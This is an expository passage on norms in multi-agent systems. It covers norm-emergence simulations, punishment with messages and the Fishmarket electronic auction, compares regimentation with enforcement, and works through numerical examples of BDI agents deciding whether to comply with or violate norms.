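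Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Two cars that meet at the junction collide unless the one on the left stops. Morales and colleagues score a norm by adding its expected payoffs in the left and right positions. Cars that never give way score 0.25, because they get a payoff only when they are on the right and the other car stops. Cars that give way to the right score 0.6. The average score is 0.425. A norm's new share is its old share multiplied by one plus the difference between its score and the average, so "give way to the right" grows from 50 to 50 × (1 + 0.6 − 0.425) = 58.75 per cent of cars. Once all the cars have adopted it, a car that ignores it will crash whenever it is the one on the left.

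In 1,000 simulations, the cars took 54 rounds on average to settle on a stable set. The program found 64 situations of four types.

| Situation | Number found | Norm adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars will collide unless one stops | 12 | give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| Two cars must both stop, for example behind a crash | 7 | both stop (100%) |
| A car follows another that might stop | 40 | stop to keep a safe distance (90%) or go (10%) |
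| A car is behind a traffic jam | 5 | stop (100%) |

The third type is the only one in which the cars sometimes adopted a risky norm. Going ahead is the better choice if the chance of a collision is below 30 per cent, since a car then gets more than 0.7 on average, and the car in front doesn't always stop.

To test stability, Morales and colleagues ran 100 more simulations in which all the cars started with one of these sets, and added cars with different norms in every round. After 400 rounds, the original set had prevailed in all 100 simulations.

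The norms that last depend on the reward cars receive for stopping. When stopping earned nothing, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When it earned 0.7 or 0.8, they avoided up to 93 per cent of collisions. When it earned as much as driving on, they settled on norms that were stable and prevented every collision, but all the cars gave way to each other and stood still indefinitely.

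The method lets a designer predict which norms a population will keep, but it does not help with the problem Axelrod studied. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot produce norms for a collective goal that conflicts with the agents' own goals, and they plan to add sanctions for that purpose. Their junction rules are closer to conventions, since breaking one is likely to cause a crash, whereas a defector in the norms game suffers nothing unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it.

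Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose changing the agents' interests by contract instead. Before the game, each agent commits to transfer a fixed share of its future payoff to the others. Suppose the agents in Axelrod's game each keep a share k of their payoffs, including losses, and divide the rest equally among the other 19. An agent that defects keeps 3k of its gain and takes on a total of 1 − k in losses from the others, which leaves it with 4k − 1. Defection therefore stops paying when agents keep no more than a quarter of their own payoffs. Nobody has to watch for violations or punish them, but the agents must give away most of their own payoffs and need some way to make the contract binding.

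### Punishment that states the norm

Where agents do have to punish, they may give up less of their own payoff if they also tell the violator which norm it broke. In *The Normative Power of Sanction*, Andrighetto and Villatoro compare punishment with and without this message in a simulation where 100 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one worked through at the start. Agents that cooperated can then punish a partner that defected. In one version, the punishment only reduces the defector's payoff. In the other, agents that have recognised a norm of cooperation also tell the defector that it violated the norm.

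The agents have a simplified form of the norm recognition module described earlier. An agent recognises the norm after receiving two messages about it and observing ten actions that comply with or defend it. From then on, the agent cooperates partly out of self-interest and partly because of the norm's salience. A punishment with a message adds 0.99 to the evidence for the norm, a silent punishment adds 0.33, and an unpunished defection subtracts 0.66.

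Punishment alone achieved cooperation when it reduced the defector's payoff by 5, but not when the reduction was 3. This fits the earlier calculation that a fine must be at least 2/p to deter defection. The agents start by punishing half of all defections, so the fine would have to be at least 4. Combined with the message, a reduction of 3 was enough, provided at least 70 of the 100 agents held the norm at the start.

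At a punishment of 5, both methods worked, but agents that stated the norm punished less often, 31,221 times against 37,757. The total cost was 51,515 instead of 62,300, about 17 per cent less. (Andrighetto and Villatoro give 20.93 per cent, which is how much more the silent method costs.) When the researchers made punishment impossible after 600 time steps, cooperation lasted longer among the agents that had received messages, which would give a designer more time to repair a failed monitoring system.

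The simulation is weak evidence that messages work, because its designers decided that a punishment with a message would count three times as much as a silent one. It mainly shows how much the cost of enforcement falls if agents respond this way. Laboratory experiments with people provide better evidence, because nobody programmed their responses. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) found that combining punishment with a message about the norm led to higher and more stable cooperation than either did alone, at a lower cost to the group.

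The message of a punishment may depend on why the punisher acts. Paying punishers, so that they no longer lose 2 each time, would address free-riding in enforcement, but it can also reduce cooperation. When Alam and Rai (2025) paid third parties to punish, in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, the people punished contributed less to others afterwards. They argue that payment makes it harder to infer the punisher's motives and the norm from a punishment. Groups did not notice the effect and rewarded severe punishment, which reduced cooperation further. Axelrod's agents could be paid without this side effect, because they infer nothing about the punisher's motives. Agents that treat punishment as evidence of a norm might react as people do if they knew the punisher was paid.

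## An electronic auction that makes its rules unbreakable

A designer who controls the platform where agents meet can make violations impossible, so that no punishment is needed. Researchers near Barcelona did this for most of the rules of an auction house for programs, modelled on the fish market in the Catalan port of Blanes. *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1997) describes both the human market and the electronic version, Fishmarket. Fishmarket is an early example of an electronic institution, a platform where programs with different owners can interact only through messages that a fixed protocol allows.

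The buyers in Blanes already bid electronically. A clock on a display board counts the price down, and buyers stop it with a single-button device that can't send a counter-offer. If two buyers press at the same moment, the system detects the tie and restarts the sale at a price 20 per cent higher, regardless of who the buyers are. Noriega calls such rules "structurally enforced" and contrasts them with rules that the staff apply at their own discretion. The designers of Fishmarket extended structural enforcement to traders' other dealings with the market.

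### One round of bidding

Trading in Fishmarket takes place in scenes, each with its own participants and protocol. The staff are programs that belong to the auction house.

| Scene | Participants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' admission | seller, seller admitter | the seller registers goods |
| Buyers' admission | buyer, buyer admitter | the buyer registers for the auction |
| Auction | auctioneer, buyers | buyers bid as the price falls |
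| Buyers' settlement | buyer, buyer manager | the buyer settles its account and collects the goods |
| Sellers' settlement | seller, seller manager | the seller collects its earnings |

Each role has its own list of permitted messages. The seller admitter may pass a new lot to the auctioneer. The auctioneer may offer goods at a price and announce a tie, a sale or a withdrawal. A buyer in the auction hall may do little more than bid or leave, and can leave only through the settlement scene.

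Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2000), in *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, set out the bidding round as an algorithm that a designer can adjust. Suppose a box of cod has a starting price of 120 and a reserve price of 80, and the price falls in steps of 10. After a failed sale the price rises by 20 per cent, and a buyer that bids more than its credit pays a fine of 10 per cent of the price. A round might then go as follows.

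1. The auctioneer offers the cod at 120 and waits for a fixed time. Nobody bids, so it offers the cod at 110 and then at 100.
2. Two buyers bid at 100. Neither gets the cod, and the auctioneer restarts at 120. (After a set number of ties in a row, it picks one of the bidders at random.)
3. The price falls to 100 again and one buyer bids, but it has only 60 in credit. It pays a fine of 10, and the auctioneer restarts at 120. A buyer that couldn't cover the fine would have to leave the room.
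4. One buyer bids at 110 and has enough credit. The program deducts 110 and declares the cod sold.

If the price had reached 80 without a bid, the auctioneer would have withdrawn the cod.

Traders have no direct access to any of this. Each one communicates with the market through an intermediary program, called an institutor, which applies the protocol's rules on who may send which message and when. It passes on a registered buyer's bid in response to an offer, but blocks bids from a buyer still in the admission room and any attempt by a buyer to announce a price. The institutor works without information about how a trader makes decisions, so it suits people and software equally well. This let Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar run a tournament between buyer programs written by undergraduates in Lausanne.

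Fishmarket's protocol lists the messages that are possible at each stage. A price announcement by a buyer isn't among them, so buyers can't announce prices even though no rule explicitly forbids it. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues call this an implicit prohibition in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*. The platform stores the permitted steps as data, but a program that searched the data for prohibitions would find none. It also couldn't distinguish a step the designer meant to forbid from one the designer never thought of.

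### The credit limit as a missing step and as a written rule

The limit on buyers' credit is implicit and hard-wired in Blanes, but written down as a prohibition in Fishmarket. In Blanes, a buyer who has spent 450,000 pesetas of a 500,000 credit can still buy lots worth up to 50,000, but the bidding device stops working above that. Fishmarket is less strict, because a buyer can make an unaffordable bid but cannot escape the fine, as in step 3.

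García-Camino and colleagues write the limit as an explicit prohibition. In words, their rule is:

*If the auctioneer has offered an item at price P, and a buyer's credit is less than P, that buyer is prohibited from bidding for the item.*

The platform adds the prohibition to a record of the institution's current state, which also contains the agents' credit, permissions, obligations and past messages. Each message a trader sends is at first only an attempt, and further rules determine what happens to it. One rule accepts a message only if it is permitted and not prohibited, which amounts to regimentation. Another discards a prohibited message and deducts 10 per cent of the sender's credit. A third kind accepts certain messages even when they are prohibited, and the designer can add a penalty. The designer can therefore change the response to a violation without redrawing the protocol or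 restating the prohibition.

For the credit limit, García-Camino and colleagues also give a rule that punishes unaffordable bids, with the same percentages as in the cod example. But a designer has to choose between blocking these bids and punishing them, because if the platform refuses every prohibited bid, the fine never applies.

Explicit norms also let the platform respond when agents fail to act. A protocol can make payment the next step, but if the buyer does nothing, the protocol just waits. In one example, an agent that has agreed to buy a car for 1,200 is obliged to pay at least that much before a deadline, and may not ask to leave the payment scene. A separate rule fines agents 20 euros for missing a deadline. The designer can also withdraw a general permission from one offender, or specify what happens when the same message is both obligatory and forbidden.

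Written rules can introduce new errors. The prohibition on unaffordable bids specifies the item but not the price, so unless another rule lifts it, the buyer remains banned from bidding on that item even after the price falls to a level it can afford. The device in Blanes doesn't have this problem. García-Camino and colleagues warn that designers have to consider the combined effect of all the rules. Their language is also meant for the platform and isn't designed to help an agent plan its own actions.

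### Removing a move or changing its payoff

In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with the distinction between regimentation and regulation. Under regulation, agents can violate a constraint, but the system gets them to choose not to, for example through sanctions. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

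Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre study this choice in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. They ask how a designer can make agents comply with a given set of norms. They represent the system as a game tree in which each branch is a move and some branches lead to states marked as violations. Regimentation removes those branches. Enforcement keeps them but changes the payoffs so that an agent can do better by complying than by any violation.

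Their simplest example has one agent with two moves. When the example is applied to the credit limit, the agent is a buyer that would gain 1 if it could get fish it can't pay for.

| Buyer's move | No norm | Regimentation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within its credit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bid beyond its credit | 1 | move removed | 0 |

The buyer overbids when there is no norm. Regimentation leaves it only one possible move. Under enforcement, it can still overbid but would earn less by doing so.

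The enforcement column includes a reward for compliance, which somebody would have to finance. A fine of 2 with no reward would also work, because compliance would then yield 0 and violation −1. An obedient buyer gets 0 and gives up the same gain of 1 under either the fine or regimentation. The costs differ because a fine requires constant monitoring, whereas removing the move mainly requires building and maintaining the platform.

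The table also assumes that a penalty always follows a violation. If another agent has to impose it, that agent may prefer not to. Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer to the game and find that the enforcer needs its own norm, which requires it to punish violations and reward compliance. That norm has to be implemented too, and so on without end, unless the designer regiments the norms or automates the sanctions at some level. Axelrod's metanorm was an attempt to solve the same problem.

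Fishmarket solves this problem by regimenting the enforcer. The auctioneer is a program that belongs to the house, and it can't let an unaffordable bid pass as a favour. The human auctioneer in Blanes has more latitude. When buyers bid by voice, the auctioneer has to detect ties by ear, and buyers may complain or haggle about the result, although the auctioneer's decision is final.

A designer can also let an action happen and undo it if it results in a violation. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a rule against throwing a six. Ordinary regimentation would have to ban every throw of the die, but a system that can reverse throws needs to cancel only the sixes. Fishmarket similarly cancels a sale when the winning bidder cannot afford the bid. This method does not work when the harm is irreversible, as in a train crash.

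### What the platform can't control

Noriega judges that electronic bidding probably made the Blanes market fairer and more reliable, though somewhat less flexible. The system treats every tie the same way, and buyers can't collude with the auctioneer over ties. Regimentation also spares agents from deciding whether to comply, which is useful in an auction where the price falls so fast that a buyer's program has little time to choose its bid.

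These benefits apply only to actions that pass through the platform. The institutor is a trader's only channel to the market, but traders may have other ways to reach each other. Buyers in Blanes are free to use mobile phones and bid for one another. Sellers must sell all their fish through the market, yet a private sale avoids 14 per cent in tax and a 2 per cent commission. The market has no way to prevent such sales itself and relies on tax inspectors. Noriega and colleagues make the same point about banks, whose systems can prevent an account from going into the red but can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

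Some rules depend on facts that the platform can't detect. Sellers in Blanes must put fish of different quality into separate lots, but they can get a better price by hiding poor fish in a good lot. Staff inspect and label each box, the auctioneer can split a suspicious lot, and buyers can return fish after a sale. Each check takes more of the market's time than the one before, and some sellers still get away with cheating.

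Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, gives one reason why obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions. To force an agent to take one action, the designer has to remove all the others. This works in a model where doing nothing is an action the designer can delete, but a program on a network can always fail to send a message. Fishmarket avoids the problem for payments by taking the price directly from the buyer's credit line. A platform can therefore guarantee that an obligation is met if it can perform the action on the agent's behalf, which it could not do for a seller who has promised to catch more fish.

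Regimentation also prevents violations that would do good. Bench-Capon describes two trains that run in opposite directions and share a narrow tunnel. To prevent a crash, the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound one is well away. If the westbound train breaks down inside, the eastbound train may have to go in slowly to rescue the passengers, which it couldn't do if the system made breaking the rule impossible.

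Grossi and colleagues write that people often assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, and that few researchers have studied such assumptions formally. Their own comparison is a formal argument without measurements, but the rules of the fish market allow a rough calculation for a single sale. Suppose a buyer with 50,000 pesetas of credit left would bid 60,000 for a lot, and the next-highest bidder would pay 52,000.

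| How the market treats the first buyer | Price of the lot | Result for that buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The bidding device stops working | 52,000 | no fish |
| The buyer can bid, but pays a 10 per cent fine | 52,000 | no fish, and a loss of 6,000 |
| The staff extend the buyer's credit | up to 60,000 | the fish |

The last row shows what usually happens in Blanes. A buyer whose device has stopped working may ask for more credit during the round. If the buyer's record is good, the staff agree and auction the lot again by voice. The seller may receive 8,000 more, but the market guarantees payment to sellers, so it takes the risk that the buyer won't pay the 10,000 beyond the original limit.

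The fine works no better than the blocked device in this case, and it leaves the buyer worse off. The buyer can break the rule, but this can't help anyone because an unaffordable bid can never win the lot. Allowing violations makes a system more flexible only if a violation can achieve something. In Blanes, the flexibility comes from staff who can override a hard-wired limit. A designer could program the same exception into Fishmarket, but only after recognising that some buyers deserve more credit.

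## Agents that weigh a rule against their own goals

Staff at the Blanes fish market can extend a buyer's credit because they can judge whether the limit makes sense for that buyer. Some researchers want agents to use similar judgement by reading a norm, comparing it with their own goals and deciding whether to obey.

### A norm as a constraint, a goal or an obligation

In 1995, Conte and Castelfranchi compared three ways of building a norm into an agent. A built-in constraint removes actions from the agent's repertoire. A built-in goal competes with the agent's other goals, and the agent treats it like any of them. An obligation is a separate item in the agent's memory. The agent believes that the norm exists and then decides whether to make compliance one of its goals.

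A robot with a goal of keeping right may drop that goal when it is late for a delivery. If the robot instead represents keeping right as an obligation, it can obey the rule, break it or look for another route that satisfies it.

Saam and Harrer reproduce the comparison, which in simplified form runs as follows.

| | Constraint | Goal | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | high, because the agent always complies | low, because a more urgent goal can displace it | average, because giving it up costs more than giving up an ordinary goal |
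| Learning | only when the system is off-line | the designer should add goals off-line | the agent can acquire norms while it runs |
| What it can express | prohibitions only | prohibitions and prescriptions, with a separate goal for each norm | prohibitions and prescriptions |
| Repair | none | the agent can try several ways to reach the goal | the agent can change its plans for complying |
| Social control | not needed | none | agents have an interest in monitoring |

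The entry on social control is based on the idea that an agent that gives something up to obey a rule will want others to obey it too. Axelrod's norms game suggests a limit to this idea, because agents that benefit from enforcement may still leave it to others.

Conte and Castelfranchi expected agents that represent norms explicitly to avoid both the useless or self-destructive behaviour that rigid routines can produce and the errors that spread when agents merely imitate each other. But the entries in the table are judgements that were not based on experiments. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted researchers to test the comparison computationally, but wrote that this was still far from possible. Their food simulation could not test it because it used only constraints.

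### Why an agent might need to break a norm

*Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) gives three reasons why a model of norms should cover agents that deliberately break them. An agent's goals can conflict with a norm, the norms of one society can conflict with each other, and an agent may belong to several societies with different rules.

Their agents also decide whether to join a society. An agent joins if the goals that membership would help are at least as important to it as the goals that the society's norms would hinder. A search program, for instance, may have to accept confidentiality and copyright rules before it can use a private database. The agent judges the norms together when it decides to join, but it can still break a particular norm afterwards. It may not be free to leave at once, since an agent that has borrowed money from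 a credit bureau has to repay it first. The weak point is that López y López and colleagues assume every agent can put a number on the importance of its goals, and do not explain how.

Other researchers worked on the agent's internal design. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Normative Agents*, set out principles and architectures for such agents. Broersen and colleagues (2001) proposed BOID, short for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A BOID agent holds all four as rules, such as "if there is a fence and it is made of wood, it must be white". It applies the rules to the facts it knows, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

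BOID's main contribution was to place obligations beside desires and to settle conflicts between them by a fixed order of priority. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that this order determines whether an agent is selfish, putting its desires first, or socially responsible, putting its obligations first. However, an agent with a fixed order does not consider how much is at stake. A socially responsible robot would wait behind a broken-down vehicle however long it took, while a selfish one would drive round it at once, whatever the traffic.

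Many other architectures let agents read norms but not choose whether to comply. In the original version of the NoA architecture, for example, agents exclude every action that would violate a norm they have adopted, so the norm is explicit but works like a constraint.

### An agent that tests its plans against the norms

In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe an agent that can choose to violate a norm. They start from the widely used belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. The agent has a library of ready-made plans, each with an event that triggers it and conditions under which it applies. Meneguzzi and colleagues add norms to this design and call the result ν-BDI, after the Greek letter they use for norms.

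One example is a flood in a region with five numbered areas. Area 1 is high-risk, meaning it contains buildings such as hospitals or prisons. When the flooding there reaches a medium level, a software assistant can use a plan to close off area 1, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third area with a higher number than the one receiving the evacuees. Two norms apply.

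- A prohibition: do not evacuate people into an unsafe area.
- An obligation: once a high-risk area is empty, send emergency services to it from one of the next three areas, which here are areas 2 to 4.

The agent deals with them as follows.

1. It stores each norm in a general form, together with a condition that activates it and a condition that ends it. The prohibition becomes active for any area that turns unsafe and ends when that area is safe again.
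2. Whenever its beliefs change, it updates the norms in force. If area 2 becomes unsafe, the agent adds the specific norm "do not evacuate people into area 2".
3. It lists every version of the plan that fits the situation. Here there are six, depending on where the people go and where the help comes from.
4. It simulates each version, action by action, on its own beliefs. After every action it updates the norms and records which ones the plan has fulfilled or violated.
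5. It scores each version and adopts the one with the highest score.

The simulation matters because a plan can activate a norm halfway through. In the example, closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. An agent that checked only the norms in force at the start would find no norm against sending people to area 2.

The score of a plan is

utility = b + f·w₁ − v·w₂

where b is the value of the plan apart from the norms, f is the number of norms it fulfils, v is the number it violates, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. With b set to 0 and both weights to 1, the six versions score as follows.

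| People go to | Help comes from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent therefore moves people to area 3 and sends help from area 4. It would violate the prohibition only if sending people to area 2 had another advantage worth more than 2, such as getting more people out in time because area 2 is closer. If the designer raised the weight of a violation from 1 to 10, the advantage would have to be worth more than 11.

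A designer can also make the agent obey every norm whose violation it can foresee. To do this, the designer sets b and w₁ to zero and has the agent reject any plan with a negative score. The agent then behaves much like one with constraints, but it still reads its norms as data and can adapt when they change. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that such an agent could move between electronic marketplaces with different payment deadlines without being reprogrammed.

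The formula counts violations without accounting for their severity, so evacuating patients into an unsafe area weighs the same as sending an ambulance from one area too far away. Meneguzzi and colleagues use it for simplicity, but a designer could give each norm its own weight.

The evaluation is also thin. Meneguzzi and colleagues report that they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical flood evacuation and that the computation required stayed within reasonable bounds. They give no measurements, leave a detailed analysis of the computation to future work, and do not compare the agent with one that treats the same norms as constraints. The example shows that the method works as designed, but not that such agents perform better, as Conte and Castelfranchi claim.

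### The blocked lane

An example with invented numbers shows what an agent can gain by weighing a norm, and what others can lose. A fallen crate blocks the lane of a robot that must keep right. Waiting for someone to remove the crate would cost the robot 30. It could pass on the left instead, but the fine for crossing is 50, and the monitor detects 40 per cent of crossings.

A robot with a built-in constraint waits and loses 30. A robot that reasons about the norm expects to lose 0.4 × 50 = 20 if it crosses, so it crosses and is better off by 10 on average. Yan and colleagues describe agents designed by Fagundes and others that decide this way, comparing the expected results of obeying and violating a norm given the penalty and the chance of detection.

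Whether the society gains from the crossing depends on the traffic. Suppose that crossing costs other robots nothing when the aisle is empty, but 60 in total when it is busy, because they have to brake and queue. The robot saves 30 either way, and the fine is a transfer that leaves the total unchanged. The society therefore gains 30 when the aisle is empty and loses 30 when it is busy.

The first crossing is justified, in the sense that the violator saves more than everyone else loses, but the second is not. Both are calculated violations, which an agent commits because the expected penalty is smaller than what it saves. The robot makes the same comparison of 20 with 30 in both aisles because it does not count the harm to others.

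Changing the size of the fine does not help. The expected fine equals the loss from waiting when the fine is 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75. Any lower fine permits both crossings, and any higher one prevents both. The designer has to change the norm to "keep right, unless your lane is blocked and the other lane is empty". The table compares the total loss to all robots from one blockage in a busy aisle and one in an empty aisle.

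| Rule | Busy aisle | Empty aisle | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | waits, 30 | waits, 30 | 60 |
| Fine of 50 | crosses, 60 | crosses, 0 | 60 |
| Fine of 100 | waits, 30 | waits, 30 | 60 |
| Fine of 100, with an exception for an empty aisle | waits, 30 | crosses, 0 | 30 |

If both kinds of blockage are equally common, the robot that reasons under a fine of 50 benefits the society no more than the robot that can't cross at all, while the exception halves the loss.

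However, a designer could build the same exception into a constrained robot, which would also reduce the loss to 30. Reasoning adds nothing once the designer has foreseen the situation and written a condition for it. It helps when the decision depends on facts that only the robot knows. Suppose one robot in a hundred carries urgent medicine and would lose 200 by waiting. Crossing in the busy aisle is then justified, since it saves 200 and the others lose only 60. The constrained robot still waits, because its rule depends only on the traffic. The reasoning robot compares 200 with an expected fine of 40 and crosses.

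The fine of 100 is still too low for some robots. One that would lose 50 by waiting also crosses in the busy aisle, because 50 is more than 40, although it costs the others 60. In general, a robot that would lose w by waiting crosses when

w > p·s,

where p is the chance of detection and s is the fine. Crossing benefits the society as a whole when

w > H,

where H is the harm to others. The two conditions agree if p·s = H, so the right fine is H/p. In the busy aisle this is 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150, and in the empty aisle it is zero. With these fines, each robot's selfish decision is also the best one for the group, and the designer does not need to know what any robot is carrying. But the designer does need to know the harm and the chance of detection, and the monitor has to record the traffic as well as the crossing.

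In a cooperative setting, the designer could leave out the fine and have the robots subtract the harm to others from their own payoffs. The robot in the busy aisle would then compare 30 with 60 and wait.

Designers can put an exception in several places. In ν-BDI it can go into the condition that activates the norm, so that the ban on crossing comes into force only when the other lane is busy. The norms of López y López and colleagues have a separate entry for exceptions. Yan and colleagues attach conditions to the sanction. In their example, an agent called alice must complete a task within three seconds. If alice fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine. Another norm then obliges an agent called bob to collect the fine within two seconds, and if bob doesn't, a further rule removes bob from the system.

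If the exception is part of the norm, a robot that crosses an empty aisle has done nothing wrong. When the exception is part of the sanction instead, the crossing still counts as a violation, so the designer can see how often robots use the exception and judge whether the norm needs to change. Either way, someone other than the robot should decide whether the exception applies, because alice could avoid every sanction if it could declare its own emergencies.

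### What reasoning costs

A ν-BDI agent has to simulate every version of every plan that might apply, whereas a constrained robot makes no decisions about the norm while it drives. The flood plan has six versions because there are six ways to choose two areas out of four. With 20 areas there would be 190 versions, and with 100 areas there would be 4,950. The agent can save some work by simulating steps shared by several versions only once.

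An earlier design, described in *Nu-BDI* by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, marks each step of each plan with the limits that current norms place on it. The number of checks grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of active norms. A library of 100 plans with up to ten steps each and 50 active norms would require up to 50,000 checks. A modern computer can handle that easily, but the agent has to repeat the checks as its norms change.

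Both designs limit computation by choosing among ready-made plans. ν-BDI looks ahead only to the end of the plan it is considering, so it can miss a violation that the plan makes unavoidable later. Agents that build plans from scratch could avoid this, but Meneguzzi and colleagues note that such planning is NP-complete for some kinds of problem.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose that a third norm in the flood example forbids taking emergency staff from areas 2 to 4. Sending help from area 4 violates this prohibition, and sending it from area 5 violates the obligation. In ν-BDI, the agent chooses by the scores instead of ranking the norms. If the two norms have equal weights, they cancel out, and the agent picks whichever plan suits it better for other reasons.

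A designer can look for conflicts before the agents run, although it isn't always clear what counts as one. In *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) imagine one rule that forbids crossing a red light and another that also forbids it but lets the driver pay a fine to make up for crossing. The two rules are logically consistent, but a driver could reasonably ask whether crossing is forbidden or is allowed for a fee. Software can search a set of norms for conflicts, but Alechina and colleagues report that the tools they reviewed had been tried only on small cases.

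Another disadvantage is that these agents can make mistakes. If the warehouse monitor detects 80 per cent of crossings, the expected fine is 40, and a robot that believes the monitor detects only 40 per cent loses 10 every time it crosses instead of waiting. Mistakes about traffic harm others. For the good of the group, a robot that is unsure whether the aisle is empty should cross only if the expected harm is below 30. If crossing a busy aisle causes a harm of 60, the robot should cross only when the chance that the aisle is busy is below 50 per cent. If it could cause a crash with a harm of 600, the chance must be below 5 per cent. The case for a constraint therefore becomes stronger as the possible harm grows and the robot's sensors get worse.

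ν-BDI makes no allowance for such uncertainty, because it assumes that every action succeeds. Another architecture, MaNEA, does allow for uncertain facts and for norms that matter more in some contexts than in others. But Meneguzzi and colleagues doubt that designers could set all the numbers it needs, since their combined effect is hard to predict.

The reasoning itself may contain errors. The earlier design turns a prohibition into a limit on plans by negating each part of it. Taken literally, the published formula turns a ban on areas 2 to 4 into a requirement that an area's number be both below 2 and above 4. No area meets this requirement, so the agent would treat every destination as forbidden. The correct condition is "below 2 or above 4". A mistake in a constraint can do just as much damage, but a constraint is usually simpler and easier to check.

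Finally, an agent that can make a justified exception can also commit a calculated violation. The robot that compares 20 with 30 treats the fine as a price, and would behave the same way if the rule were replaced by a charge of 50 for crossing, payable only if seen. Conte and Castelfranchi's obligation is meant to be more than a price, since the agent should lose more by giving it up than by giving up an ordinary goal. The violation weight in ν-BDI has this effect. If the robot in the blocked lane counted 15 for breaking the rule as such, the total against crossing would be 20 + 15 = 35, which is more than 30, so it would wait, while the robot with the medicine would still cross.

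A designer who builds all the robots can choose this weight. In a non-cooperative setting, each owner would do better with a weight of zero.

Even justified violations can reduce the value of a norm. Robots can drive round corners at full speed if they know that everyone keeps right, but they have to slow down if others may come towards them on the left. Suppose that one robot saves 30 units by crossing an empty aisle, while 40 robots each lose 1 unit by taking more care. The group is then worse off by 10 units, although the crossing itself harmed nobody. An exception with a clear condition limits this loss because other robots can predict when it applies. If the exception depends on what a robot is carrying, others can't predict it unless that robot announces it.

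### Running both kinds of agent on one task

The test Conte and Castelfranchi wanted requires agents that differ only in how they hold the norm. Criado Pacheco's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, sets up such a comparison with simulated firemen in a burning building. One type of fireman has no norms, another has norms as constraints, and the third uses the n-BDI architecture, which lets it decide whether to comply. The thesis measures overall success and the shares of victims and firemen who survive. It repeats the comparison for low, medium and high values of the thresholds that govern how the firemen treat risk and norms.

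These measures suit the question because breaking a rule can help one group at the expense of another. A fireman who ignores a safety rule to reach a victim may save the victim but die himself. It is also important to vary the thresholds, because a reasoning agent can be so cautious that it behaves like a constrained one, or so bold that the norms hardly affect it.

The result of any such test depends heavily on which situations it includes. If the designer of the constraints knows every situation in advance, the constrained agents can do as well as agents that reason, with less computation, as in the blocked lane with an exception for empty aisles. If the test includes a situation that the constraints don't cover, such as the urgent medicine, the agents that reason have an advantage. A fair comparison would have one team write the constraints and another choose the situations.

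Staller and Petta's version of the food simulation comes close to such a comparison, and its agents did best when they always obeyed the rule. But every theft in that simulation destroys strength, so it has no case like the empty aisle, where breaking the rule would harm nobody.

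## Learning agents that are punished in public

The flood assistant can weigh a norm only because somebody has written it down and given it a weight. Agents that learn from experience can start with no norms. They act, see whom the others punish, and adjust their behaviour.

### What an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that paid. One widely used method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q of the total reward, now and later, that an action will bring in a given situation. After each step the program corrects its estimate:

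new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Best next Q" is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. Suppose an agent values an action at 2, receives a reward of 5 for it and expects no further reward. With α at 0.1, its estimate rises to 2.3, and repeating the experience moves it towards 5.

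Learners of this kind tend to exhaust a shared resource, because an agent's reward includes everything it takes but only a fraction of the damage. Suppose ten agents share some berry bushes. Stripping a bush gives an agent 1 extra berry but destroys 3 future berries, which the ten would have divided. The agent gains 1 berry and loses 0.3, so it learns to strip bushes. But if every agent strips one, each gains 1 berry and loses 3. The loss also comes later and depends on what the other nine did, so a learner can hardly trace it to its own action.

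Evolving agents can fall into the same trap. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulate agents whose moods affect how much they eat. Their resource grows by an average of 10 units per step and each agent uses 0.1 units per step, so it could support 100 agents indefinitely. When the agents only competed, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and the population collapsed. When they could also punish others for taking too much, they evolved to eat less in a bad mood.

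### Three colours of berry

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn norms by watching whom others punish. The agents don't need access to each other's programs or rewards, which rival companies might refuse to share. For example, self-driving cars could learn local customs from a shared record of who honks at whom.

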